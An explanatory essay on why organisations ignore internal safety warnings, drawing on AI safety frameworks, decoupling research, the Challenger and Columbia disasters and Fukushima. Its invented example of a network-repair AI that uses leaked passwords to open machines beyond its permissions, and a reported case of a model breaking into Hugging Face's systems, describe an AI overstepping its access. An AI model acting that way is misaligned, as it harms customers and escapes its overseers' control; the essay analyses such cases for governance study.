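# Ignored safety assessments: how organisations treat internal warnings, and how outsiders can tell a real safety function from window dressing

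## What an internal safety assessment is and what can happen to it

An internal safety assessment is a finding about risk that someone inside an organisation gives to its decision-makers before or during the risky activity. Examples include an engineer telling a launch manager that a seal may fail in the cold, a bank's risk officer writing that a trading desk could lose more than the bank can afford, and a tester at an AI company reporting that a new model can break into computers. Many organisations that do dangerous work have a safety function, meaning people and procedures that assess the risks of the organisation's own activities and advise on, or decide, what to do about them.

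Some organisations go ahead despite what their internal safety assessors found, and some never reply to the assessors. A regulator, investor or job candidate can see a safety team on the organisation chart and a product on the market, but has to work out whether the team influenced the product.

An internal safety assessment can cover a company's own use of an AI system as well as its sale. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it, and they expect the most advanced systems to be used there first. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by its own employees, and use by outsiders. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, so a warning can be raised and ignored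 long before a public product exists.

### From test result to decision

In an invented case, a company has built an AI model that repairs faults in computer networks and wants to start selling it in three weeks. Two testers give the model 50 practice faults to repair on a closed network. Their evidence is the records of 6 of the 50 runs, in which the model comes across a password in a log file and uses it to open a machine it has no permission to touch.

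The finding is the testers' conclusion from the evidence, here that the model sometimes exceeds its permissions to finish a repair when a password is within reach. Careful testers also state how uncertain the finding is. Six in 50 is 12%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 24%, and the rate on a customer's network may differ from the rate on a practice network.

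Based on the finding, the head of the safety function recommends selling the model only as an adviser that proposes repairs, until engineers have built a check that makes it ask before it opens a new machine. The finding is a claim of fact, but the recommendation adds a judgement about how much risk is too much, so a reasonable person can accept the finding and reject the recommendation.

The decision owner, here the head of products, comes next. This is the named person or body that has the authority to proceed or stop and answers for the choice. After she decides, there should be a follow-up in which an engineer builds the check, a tester reruns the 50 faults, and someone tells her whether the problem has gone away. This step is easy to skip because by then everyone has moved on to the next model.

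Real assessment processes have more steps. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on the gravest risks of its models, staff compile test results into a Capabilities Report. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reads it and can conclude that the model has crossed a danger threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper research. For a model over the threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose other conditions.

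OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision, which can include accepting any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision and the board can reverse it. Leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and may decide without the group's participation, so on paper the group has no veto.

That arrangement dates from April 2025 and is changing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the policy, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its November account of the three stages, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas the 2025 text had the group review every deployment in scope. The looser wording may reflect only that the newer process also covers training.

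### The three-lines model

The people in this chain answer to different superiors. The usual scheme for sorting them is *The Three Lines Model*, a 2020 revision by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body, of an older scheme called "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who make and deliver the product and manage its risks. In the invented case, these are the engineers and the head of products. The second line is the specialists who help the first line with risk, monitor it and challenge it. Here they are the testers and the head of safety. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else's handling of risk works and reports to the governing body, usually a board of directors.

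Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, writes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, and the chief auditor tells the board how far it can trust that report.

Risk specialists are part of management. A chief risk officer may gain some independence by reporting straight to the board, but the IIA still counts the role as management, and it describes specialists who set limits and policies as "in the kitchen making sausages". Only the auditors are independent of management, because they answer to the governing body and have unfettered access to people and data. A head of products who overrules a head of safety is therefore not breaking the model, which leaves responsibility for risk with the people who take it.

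The model is popular, but how well it works is less clear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed the model, though the figure excludes respondents who had never heard of it. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He also reports critics' objections that the people who take risks often profit from them, that the specialists are too close to those people and may lack the skill to challenge them, and that the specialists may not realise they see only what those people choose to show them. At the time, he found no sign that the large technology companies or the AI labs had adopted the model, although the large companies did have internal auditors.

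### Safety frameworks and system cards

Outsiders rarely see the memos that pass between these people. For AI companies they have two kinds of published document instead.

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do at stated thresholds. A good one is built around if-then rules. If tests show a given level of danger, the company must have a given level of protection in place, and if it cannot, it pauses. OpenAI, for instance, has a "High" threshold for hacking ability. A model that crosses it, for example by being able to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, needs safeguards while it is still in development.

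*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria from established risk management. The highest score was 34%, the lowest was 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies qualified the most consequential steps, such as pausing development, with "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often left unclear who had the final say. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it commits to.

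The documents now also have legal weight. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, with fines of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework. Stelling and colleagues add that it is not yet quite clear what would count as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit these laws, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

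A system card is the document an AI developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release. Its policy provides for disclosing the scope of testing, the results and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy, but allows OpenAI to redact or summarise this information.

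If the company with the network model published both documents, its framework would set out in advance what the company does about a model that exceeds its permissions, and its system card might report the 6 runs in 50. Both could still omit that the head of safety had advised against the release. A model used only inside the company may have no system card, which is why Stix and colleagues propose that companies write one before internal deployment, for selected staff and government agencies.

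### Seven things that can happen to a warning

Back in the invented company, the recommendation to sell the model only as an adviser is now with the head of products.

| Response | What it looks like here |
| --- | --- |
| She acts on it | She sells the adviser version and assigns engineers to build the check. |
| She overrides it with written reasons | She releases the full model and records that customers' own access controls will contain the fault. |
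| She narrows it | She treats the finding as a problem with passwords in log files, has engineers clean up the logs, and releases the full model. |
| She defers it for more study | She asks for 500 more runs but does not move the release date. |
| She leaves it unanswered | The memo sits in her inbox and the model goes on sale on the planned day. |
| She suppresses it | She tells the testers to keep the result out of the report to the board. |
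| She punishes its author | She takes the tester who repeated the warning off the project. |

Some of these responses overlap. More study is a sound response if the result could change the decision and the release waits for it. If the release doesn't wait, the study is a way to avoid answering the warning. Narrowing the finding is also right when the evidence supports only the narrower claim. In this case, the testers saw the model misuse only passwords from log files, so the head of products is partly right, but she has no test of whether the model would pick up a password somewhere else.

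OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is a real example of the top row. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after evaluating Astra, a model it had not yet released, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for hacking and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models meant for release, and that its largest planned training run of that kind remained on hold. But another OpenAI model had by then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited that incident as a reason alongside the Astra finding, so outsiders cannot tell how much the finding would have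 achieved alone.

### Why an override is not in itself a failure

An override is a decision to proceed against an internal safety assessment, whether or not anyone records the reasons. Some overrides are wrong, but the decision owner has to weigh things that the assessors may not have in view, such as the harm to people if a hospital's network stays broken for three more weeks.

Assessors also raise false alarms, and if real dangers are rare, most alarms can be false even when the assessors are good. Suppose 5 of every 100 releases would do serious harm. The assessors catch 4 of those 5, but also object to 10 of the 95 harmless ones. That makes 14 warnings, 10 of them false, and a head of products who hears them all will remember the false ones.

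This does not mean she can ignore the next warning, because a large enough harm can outweigh a record of false alarms. If *p* is the chance that a warning is right, *H* the harm that stopping would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping, then on a simple comparison of expected costs she should stop whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. With *p* at 4/14, she should stop whenever the harm is more than 3.5 times the cost of stopping. By that test, preventing a break-in at a hospital probably easily justifies a three-week delay, but sparing some customers annoyance probably does not.

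How a company responds to a warning depends a lot on whether someone must prove that the danger is real or that it isn't. Help Net Security reports that when OpenAI's automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company accepts that false alarms will sometimes interrupt work. A company that stops only once testers have proved the danger will override more warnings, even if everyone acts in good faith.

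### Three explanations for an unheeded warning

Suppose nobody answered the memo, the full model went on sale, and a month later it accessed a customer's payroll server. There are three broad explanations for why the warning had no effect.

Poor evaluation means that the assessment was wrong, vague, late or badly supported. Here the testers were right that the model was dangerous, but perhaps they wrote only that it "may show unexpected access behaviour" and sent their memo the night before the launch. Schuett gives several reasons why AI evaluations go wrong: developers may never test for a given ability, laboratory results may not hold in real-world use, and the testers are often the same people who build the model and want it released. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the last problem with a guideline that development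 and testing should be under separate management.

Mismanagement means the assessment was sound and the organisation meant to take it into account, but somebody lost it, deferred it or wrongly overrode it. For example, the head of products might be on leave while her deputy and the legal department each think the other has the memo.

The remaining explanation is that the safety function had a cosmetic role, meaning the company kept it for appearance and it had no real way to affect decisions. The company did not answer the memo because it never answers memos from that team. Sociologists would call this decoupling, a lasting gap between an organisation's formal structures and what it does. Schuett describes a milder version. A pause would cost an AI developer so much that its staff have strong incentives to find their safeguards adequate, and they may tick the framework's boxes without doing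 what it was for. He argues from incentives and does not document a case.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Poor evaluation requires better tests, more time and clearer writing. Mismanagement requires a named decision owner, a deadline for the answer and someone to follow up. A cosmetic role requires a shift in power, and the people who hold that power are unlikely to give it up voluntarily, so the board or people outside the company may have to push for the change.

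One case can also have more than one cause. A company that does not intend to listen has little reason to pay for good testers, so a cosmetic role tends to produce poor evaluations, which then give management a respectable reason not to listen. An investigator who blames only the weak memo will recommend a bigger testing budget, which will improve the memos but won't get the head of products to answer them.

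## Why organisations keep safety functions they do not heed

A company that ignores its safety team may still benefit from having one. The team may make regulators more patient, help persuade customers to sign contracts, or attract recruits who would not otherwise join. Sociologists have studied this kind of arrangement since the 1970s, at first mostly in schools, hospitals and personnel offices. In much of what they describe, nobody lies or decides that the safety function should be powerless.

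### Safety as something a proper organisation has

Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many departments and procedures that seem to do little for the work, partly because the law, public opinion and the professions treat them as marks of a properly run organisation. Having these structures makes an organisation look responsible and helps it answer a charge of negligence, whether or not the structures work. Safety is one of the paper's examples. Organisations take on safety professionals and programmes once these exist and laws and unions expect them.

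Sometimes the structure gets in the way of the work. In the invented company that sells a network-repair model, following the safety team's advice would delay the launch and lose sales, but customers expect a safety team and the company would lose some of them if it closed the team. So the company keeps the team, and the product staff work around it. This is decoupling, and Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations keep it stable. Managers leave the work to professionals and don't look closely. They set vague goals and count activity instead of results ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Inspections become ceremonial, because real ones might turn up something embarrassing.

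Meyer and Rowan did not think this was fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things go right. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies go along with this, accepting credentials without checking them because that is easier and more predictable.

This pattern probably fits safety functions better than most departments, because when nothing goes wrong, it is hard to tell whether the team prevented an accident or there was none to prevent. If this mechanism is at work, an outsider should expect companies in the same industry to have safety functions with similar titles and committees but very different habits. The companies would also publish counts of tests run and staff trained without mentioning anything that changed as a result. However, Meyer and Rowan offered propositions and illustrations, and left most of the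 testing to others.

### Doing what the policy says, to little effect

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this gap between policy and practice is now less common and less consequential than means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy does little for its stated goal. Outsiders demand more transparency than they used to, and a company caught ignoring its own policy looks dishonest. Following the policy is safer, particularly if nobody can measure whether it helps.

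Suppose the network company promises to run 300 safety tests on every model, and does. None of the tests includes an exposed password, so a model that would use one to access machines without permission can still pass all 300. An auditor would find that the company had kept its promise, but the customer's payroll server would be no safer from such a model.

Bromley and Powell expect such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals, because they keep trying to monitor work whose connection to the goal is unclear. An outsider would see new committees, frequent policy revisions and a growing number of documents, but would struggle to find anyone who could name the accident that these measures make less likely. Frequent revisions alone prove little, since a company in a fast-moving field should revise its tests often.

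### Symbolic compliance with law

The law can encourage organisations to keep safety functions they do not heed. The American civil rights laws of the 1960s banned discrimination at work but did not spell out what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how equal-opportunity offices and written anti-discrimination rules spread in response. These were visible signs of effort that could still leave managers much of their freedom over whom to hire and promote.

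In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases. They found that judges increasingly took the existence of employers' anti-discrimination structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Because employers had created these structures, they had in effect helped to write the standard that courts applied to them.

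Privacy may be a similar case. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) cites Waldman's argument that technology companies produce extensive privacy paperwork while keeping their privacy staff away from product decisions. AI safety law meets at least one of the conditions Edelman described, since it is still unclear what would violate California's SB 53. A company that answers a question about a harm by listing its procedures may be complying only symbolically.

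### Faking it or muddling through

An outsider who finds a gap between a company's policy and its practice will want to know whether the company is deceiving people or is just badly organised. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, compared 17 multinational companies with social responsibility policies. They matched companies of similar size in the same industry, some of which had carried out their policies much more fully than others. They interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as regulators, unions and campaign groups, and looked for combinations of conditions that went with decoupling, the gap between policy and practice.

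They found two kinds of decoupling, which they call evasive and emergent. In evasive decoupling, outsiders could not easily see what the company was doing, and its managers thought of social responsibility mainly as a way to reduce risk. An executive at one such company, a food producer, said, "We have received reputation awards but need to change our internal behavior." In emergent decoupling, outsiders could see what the company was doing fairly well but disagreed about what they wanted from it. The managers also disagreed, and acted differently from one another. An outsider who dealt with one such technology company said, "It really depends on the individual you're dealing with."

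Secrecy did not by itself lead to faking. Another food producer was just as hard for outsiders to see into, but it carried out its policies, and its managers saw business opportunities in doing so. Conflicting answers from different divisions do not settle whether a company is faking, because managers disagreed with each other in both groups. A better clue to evasion is a public account far more polished than anything the company lets outsiders check. *Grammar of decoupling*, a later paper by the same researchers (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2016), proposes that deception shows in the linguistic properties of a company's statements rather than in their content.

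The two combinations account for only about 58% of the decoupling in the sample. At one extractive company that fits neither, the managers agreed on their responsibilities but did little to meet them. Social responsibility is also a vaguer goal than preventing an explosion, so muddling through may be more common there than in safety work.

### The Challenger launch

NASA had a clear goal of preventing explosions, but its engineers and managers still came to accept a dangerous fault. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, with the second as a backup for the first.

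In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used NASA's records to trace how engineers and managers came to think the shuttle's booster joint was safe enough. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the joint's O-rings, but on the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, it burned away about 0.05 inches of one. Engineers then cut notches deeper than that in test rings, found that the rings still sealed, and concluded that the joint could tolerate the damage.

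The same sequence then recurred for years. A shuttle came back with damaged rings, somebody formally recorded a problem, engineers studied it, managers formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. The damage they accepted each time became part of the experience they used to judge the next case. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, engineers found soot where gas had blown past a first ring. On a flight that spring, gas burned through a first ring and damaged its backup. NASA responded with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone had dealt with the problem. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then waived the constraint for each later flight. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept as normal what they would earlier have treated as a warning.

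On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended in a telephone conference that NASA not launch unless the rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the ring temperature on the coldest previous launch. The managers at Marshall attacked this recommendation, arguing that gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so it was not clear from the data that cold was to blame, and that Thiokol had approved the same joint for flight many times. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

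Thiokol's staff left the line to talk among themselves for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again against launching. A senior executive, Jerald Mason, told the vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend the launch without polling the engineers. Thiokol sent a signed recommendation to NASA, whose managers had not heard the private discussion. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had thought to invite NASA's own safety staff to the conference.

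The commission also showed that the engineers had a stronger case than they presented. Rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights with a joint temperature of 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The engineers' charts concentrated on the flights with damage and left out the many warm flights without any, which made the pattern hard to see.

Vaughan found that NASA's waivers before the Challenger disaster, which looked like rule-breaking, were a procedure within the agency's rules, and that managers had followed it and recorded their reasons. She had begun with a suspicion similar to the common reading of the disaster, that managers knowingly gambled with lives to keep to a schedule, but she gave it up. Marshall's managers questioned every contractor's argument hard. They did not think an observation without numbers was enough to stop a launch, and the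 engineers had worked by the same standard for years. In Vaughan's account, the pressure to keep flying caused harm gradually, by changing what everyone thought was reasonable. The dispute over whether to launch also did not reach the officials with final authority.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, disagreed. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he treated the launch decision as an exercise of power in which engineers objected and their superiors overruled them. Vaughan's explanation seems to fit the four years of accepted damage better than it fits the half hour when Thiokol's managers reversed a clear recommendation while their main customer waited.

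Outsiders can recognise normalisation of deviance by a limit that keeps moving, even when the paperwork is in good order, as NASA's was. For example, a company may accept a result that its own earlier documents ruled out, on the grounds that nothing bad happened last time. Investigators of the 2003 Columbia accident found that NASA had come to accept damage from falling foam in much the same way.

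### What AI ethics workers report

No one has published an archive like NASA's for an AI company, so the closest evidence comes from interviews. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former "responsible AI" staff at technology companies. Four of the 25 worked in machine learning without that focus, and the researchers included them to learn how colleagues saw the ethics staff.

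Most product teams were friendly and agreed with the ethics staff in principle, but they had a launch date to meet. Product managers controlled the time and money, and their companies rewarded them for headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. Ethics staff had no measure that counted as much. An intern at one large company had to look for proof that ignoring a harm would lose the company more money than slowing the product down to prevent it, and he did not think he ever saw any. He also had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganising its teams.

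The ethics staff had no authority, so they relied on persuasion. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. People who pressed harder took a personal risk. One man left his company because he expected to become its whistleblower and saw no protection for himself.

A director outside the ethics team said in an interview that he had never needed to consult the fairness team and that problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies whether they had heard of a responsible AI team at their company. Of the six who replied, one had.

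The researchers contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually free to talk. The researchers also withheld the companies' names, so nobody else can check the accounts. The interviewees mostly dealt with fairness and similar harms, so companies may respond differently to a team that tests whether a model can help build a weapon.

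Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight companies in 2023 and also found that staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over getting anyone to fix them. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures recalled being asked to help on a major product three months before its launch and being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." But several interviewees accepted that their job was to inform and that product managers should decide, which is also how the three-lines model divides the work.

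Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management jobs for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsible use of AI looks like was a challenge. In the interviews, some product managers, usually at larger companies, assumed that another team had already dealt with responsible use. One said he was "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

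The ethics staff think the product managers decide, and some product managers think somebody else has checked. A warning can therefore go unheeded without anyone rejecting it. An outsider who can speak to both groups should ask each who can delay a launch, and compare the answers.

A newer study, *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026), gives the problem another name but adds little evidence. It compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition weakens ethical oversight even where the formal structures remain. Frimpong worked alone from public documents, without interviews or internal records, and chose companies that already had known disputes and strong competitors. Because he included no company under little competitive pressure, he cannot show that competition weakened oversight. He admits that conflict at Microsoft is less visible but still takes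 the company as a sign that even mature oversight is at risk, so it is hard to see what evidence would have counted against his argument. A better test of his argument would be to follow one safety team's influence as its company's competitors catch up.

### How a symbolic function can gain power

A safety function that starts out weak can become stronger. Sociologists use the term "recoupling" for when an organisation's practice moves back into line with its policy. A company may hire specialists for appearances, but the specialists often believe in the work. They build tests and forms and offer them to willing teams. If senior managers later make the forms compulsory, a team that wants to skip them has to explain why.

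Ahlawat and colleagues found that this had happened at several companies. Ethics staff first made release reviews optional, and one remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The reviews later became mandatory with support from leadership. At the companies with the most developed processes, a product usually had to pass several checkpoints, with specific people required to approve it at each one. A small minority of Ali and colleagues' interviewees also described mandatory assessments that could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval.

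According to Smith and colleagues, recoupling usually needs outside pressure or commitment from senior leaders, and their survey fits that view. People who reported a company policy on generative AI had 14 times the odds of also reporting adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. This does not mean they were 14 times as likely to report it. If 5 in 100 people without a policy reported such testing, about 43 in 100 people with one would, or roughly nine times as many. Because the survey collected self-reports at a single point in time, it cannot show whether the policy led to the testing or whether careful companies tend to have both.

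Longer-run evidence on the kind of office that Edelman studied comes from *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), which used data on 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training and diversity evaluations for managers did the least to raise the share of women and black people in management. The broadest gains came where employers made someone responsible for the result, such as a full-time member of staff or a committee, and training also worked better in those workplaces. So a structure that may begin as a symbol can change decisions, at least if someone is responsible for the outcome.

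In AI companies, such gains have so far been narrow and easy to reverse. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff got their way mainly on problems they could present as a legal risk or a product flaw. Several interviewees lost their jobs shortly before or after the study, and one said that a team's work "can be wiped out overnight". A single organisation chart won't show these gains or losses. It is more useful to check whether a review that was optional last year is compulsory now, and whether the people who ran it are still there.

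## How to find out why a warning was not acted on

After an accident, it often emerges that someone inside the organisation saw the danger coming. An investigator can ask six questions, in this order, to tell whether poor evaluation, mismanagement or a cosmetic role kept the warning from having any effect:

1. What did the assessment say, and when?
2. Was it sound, given what people knew at the time?
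3. Did it reach someone able to act?
4. What answer came back, and with what reasons?
5. Did anyone provide the means to act?
6. What happened to its author, and to the next warning?

Answers to the first two questions should come from documents written before the accident, such as the memo, test records and minutes, because people may later remember their warnings as clearer than they were. At the invented network company, for example, a memo that gave the 6 runs in 50 would have been clear enough to act on, but one that mentioned only "unexpected access behaviour" would not.

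For the third question, the investigator needs the name of a person who received the warning and had the authority to stop the work. A copy in a shared folder doesn't count. If that person gave reasons for their answer, the investigator can check whether they addressed the finding. The fifth question is there because a manager can agree with the engineers and then give them no time, money or access to fix the problem.

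The sixth question takes the longest to answer but is the best test of whether a safety role is cosmetic. Any organisation can lose one memo, but if it also sidelines the author and treats the next warning the same way, the loss was probably not accidental.

| Question | Poor evaluation | Mismanagement | Cosmetic role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it said, and when | Vague, or too late to use | Clear and in time | Clear and in time, or toned down by staff who expected no effect |
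| Soundness | The evidence did not support it | The evidence supported it | Often sound, but nobody in charge checked |
| Who received it | The right person | The wrong person, or several who each left it to another | Someone with no power, or a leader who had already decided |
| The answer | A reasoned objection to the evidence | None, or one that missed the point | A reply about loyalty or rank, or the usual silence |
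| Means to act | Available once the evidence improved | Promised but late or missing | Never there |
| Author and next warning | The author improves the tests and gets a hearing | The next warning gets through once someone repairs the process | The author suffers for it and the next warning fails too |

Real cases rarely fit in one column, so all six questions are worth asking even if the answers to the first two seem sufficient.

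### Columbia: a bad model and a cancelled request

NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people aboard. About 82 seconds after its launch on 16 January, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructs the 16 days in between from emails, logs and meeting transcripts.

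Engineers spotted the strike on film the day after the launch. None of their cameras had a clear view of where the foam hit, so they asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, which the American military might be able to take. On 21 January the Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, also asked for pictures. Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, wrote that without them its answers could range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Three days later, still without pictures, the team reported that its analysis did not show a danger to the flight, but stressed how uncertain this was. So the managers had received an early request for better evidence, followed by a hedged reassurance.

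The request was sound, but the reassurance was a case of poor evaluation. The team estimated the foam's size and speed well, then put them into Crater, a formula that predicts how deep debris will dig into the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's underside. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches. This piece was about 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. For debris of a given shape, the depth Crater predicts is proportional to the diameter, which was 6 inches here. Engineers had validated the formula only for diameters up to 2 inches. The analyst had used Crater only twice before and did not consult the more experienced engineers at another Boeing office.

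Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated damage in tests with small pieces and did not account for the tile's tougher bottom layer. Nobody had checked whether those arguments held for such a large piece.

The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, a reinforced carbon, and the engineers had only a similar formula for it, based on tests with ice. The formula predicted a hole at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one of their scenarios had the foam hitting the edge at 21 degrees. They judged that the foam would not break through because it was less dense than ice, but it had already made a hole in the edge.

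Engineers made three requests for pictures. The Debris Assessment Team sent its request through an engineering department instead of through the managers running the flight, and those managers thought the engineers wanted the pictures but did not need them. On 22 January one manager asked the military to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight, asked four colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures. None of them knew of one, and NASA cancelled the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. Ham has said she did not know that the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, but she never asked its members.

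Managers refused the engineers' request for pictures and gave no reasons the engineers could use. A contractor's manager told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek pictures only if there was a "mandatory need", and when investigators later asked what that meant, most of the team shrugged. The engineers needed the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but the managers wanted proof of bad damage before getting them. As before the Challenger launch, the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove it was safe.

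According to notes the investigators obtained, Ham also said that "even if we saw something, we couldn't do anything about it". Nobody had checked whether this was true. After the accident, NASA worked out that it could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary tests. Columbia's crew could have stretched their supplies until 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide from the air would have run out.

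The Columbia Accident Investigation Board considered a rescue challenging but feasible, although it would have exposed a second crew to the same danger from foam. A rescue depended on managers knowing about the damage before 22 January, the day they cancelled the request. The five days that passed before anyone acted on the first request may therefore have mattered more than the cancellation.

Team members told the investigators that they had feared ridicule from colleagues and managers if they spoke up more. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his superiors.

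NASA managers had also put off acting on an earlier warning. A large piece of foam came off the same part of the tank on a flight in October 2002, and NASA's photo analysts recommended a classification that would have required the agency to resolve the problem before flying again. Managers chose a weaker classification and set a deadline that fell after the next launch. They later postponed the deadline until after Columbia's return.

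Most of these answers point to mismanagement. The managers wanted the team's results and set a date for them, but nobody took charge of the team. At the meeting on 24 January, the managers heard a spoken summary without the team's charts and asked no technical questions, and the official minutes do not mention the foam.

The role of NASA's own safety staff was closer to cosmetic. They attended the meetings but challenged no one, and the agency's most senior safety official left the decision about pictures to the shuttle managers. In its chapter on organisational causes, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board calls what remained "the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". That describes decay more than pretence, and the safety staff may well have believed they were doing their jobs.

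### TEPCO: an estimate that the courts could not agree on

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant in Japan, run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and cut off the power. Three reactors melted down. In 2002, a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, had published a long-term forecast of large earthquakes off the Pacific coast. In 2008, a TEPCO subsidiary had estimated that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, well above the ground the buildings stood on.

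The estimate was specific, came almost three years before the disaster, and reached executives who could have ordered protection. They deferred the decision for further study, on the grounds that the forecast behind the estimate was too uncertain. They relied instead on a method published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002 that assumed no tsunami would start off the coast of Fukushima.

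Meanwhile the plant lacked the protection that the estimate called for. Shareholders who later sued the executives argued that even a modest step, such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground, would have helped, according to AFP's *$92 bn damage order against ex-bosses of Fukushima operator overturned* (2025).

The court cases were about the executives' delay, not retaliation against the engineers, so the sixth question has to be answered from what happened to later requests. *News Watch*, from the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), claims that executives delayed and rejected measures that employees had asked for, even though the company's Executive Committee had approved them. If this is right, it is a strong sign of mismanagement, but CNIC campaigns against nuclear power and is not a neutral source.

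That leaves the second question, whether the estimate was sound given what people knew in 2008. Japanese judges have answered it in different ways:

- In September 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former executives of criminal negligence. It doubted that the government's forecast was "objectively reliable".
- In July 2022 the same court, in the shareholders' civil case, found that the forecast had "a considerable scientific reliability", as The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022) reported. It ordered four former executives to pay about 13 trillion yen.
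- In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals. It held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size, according to Newsday.
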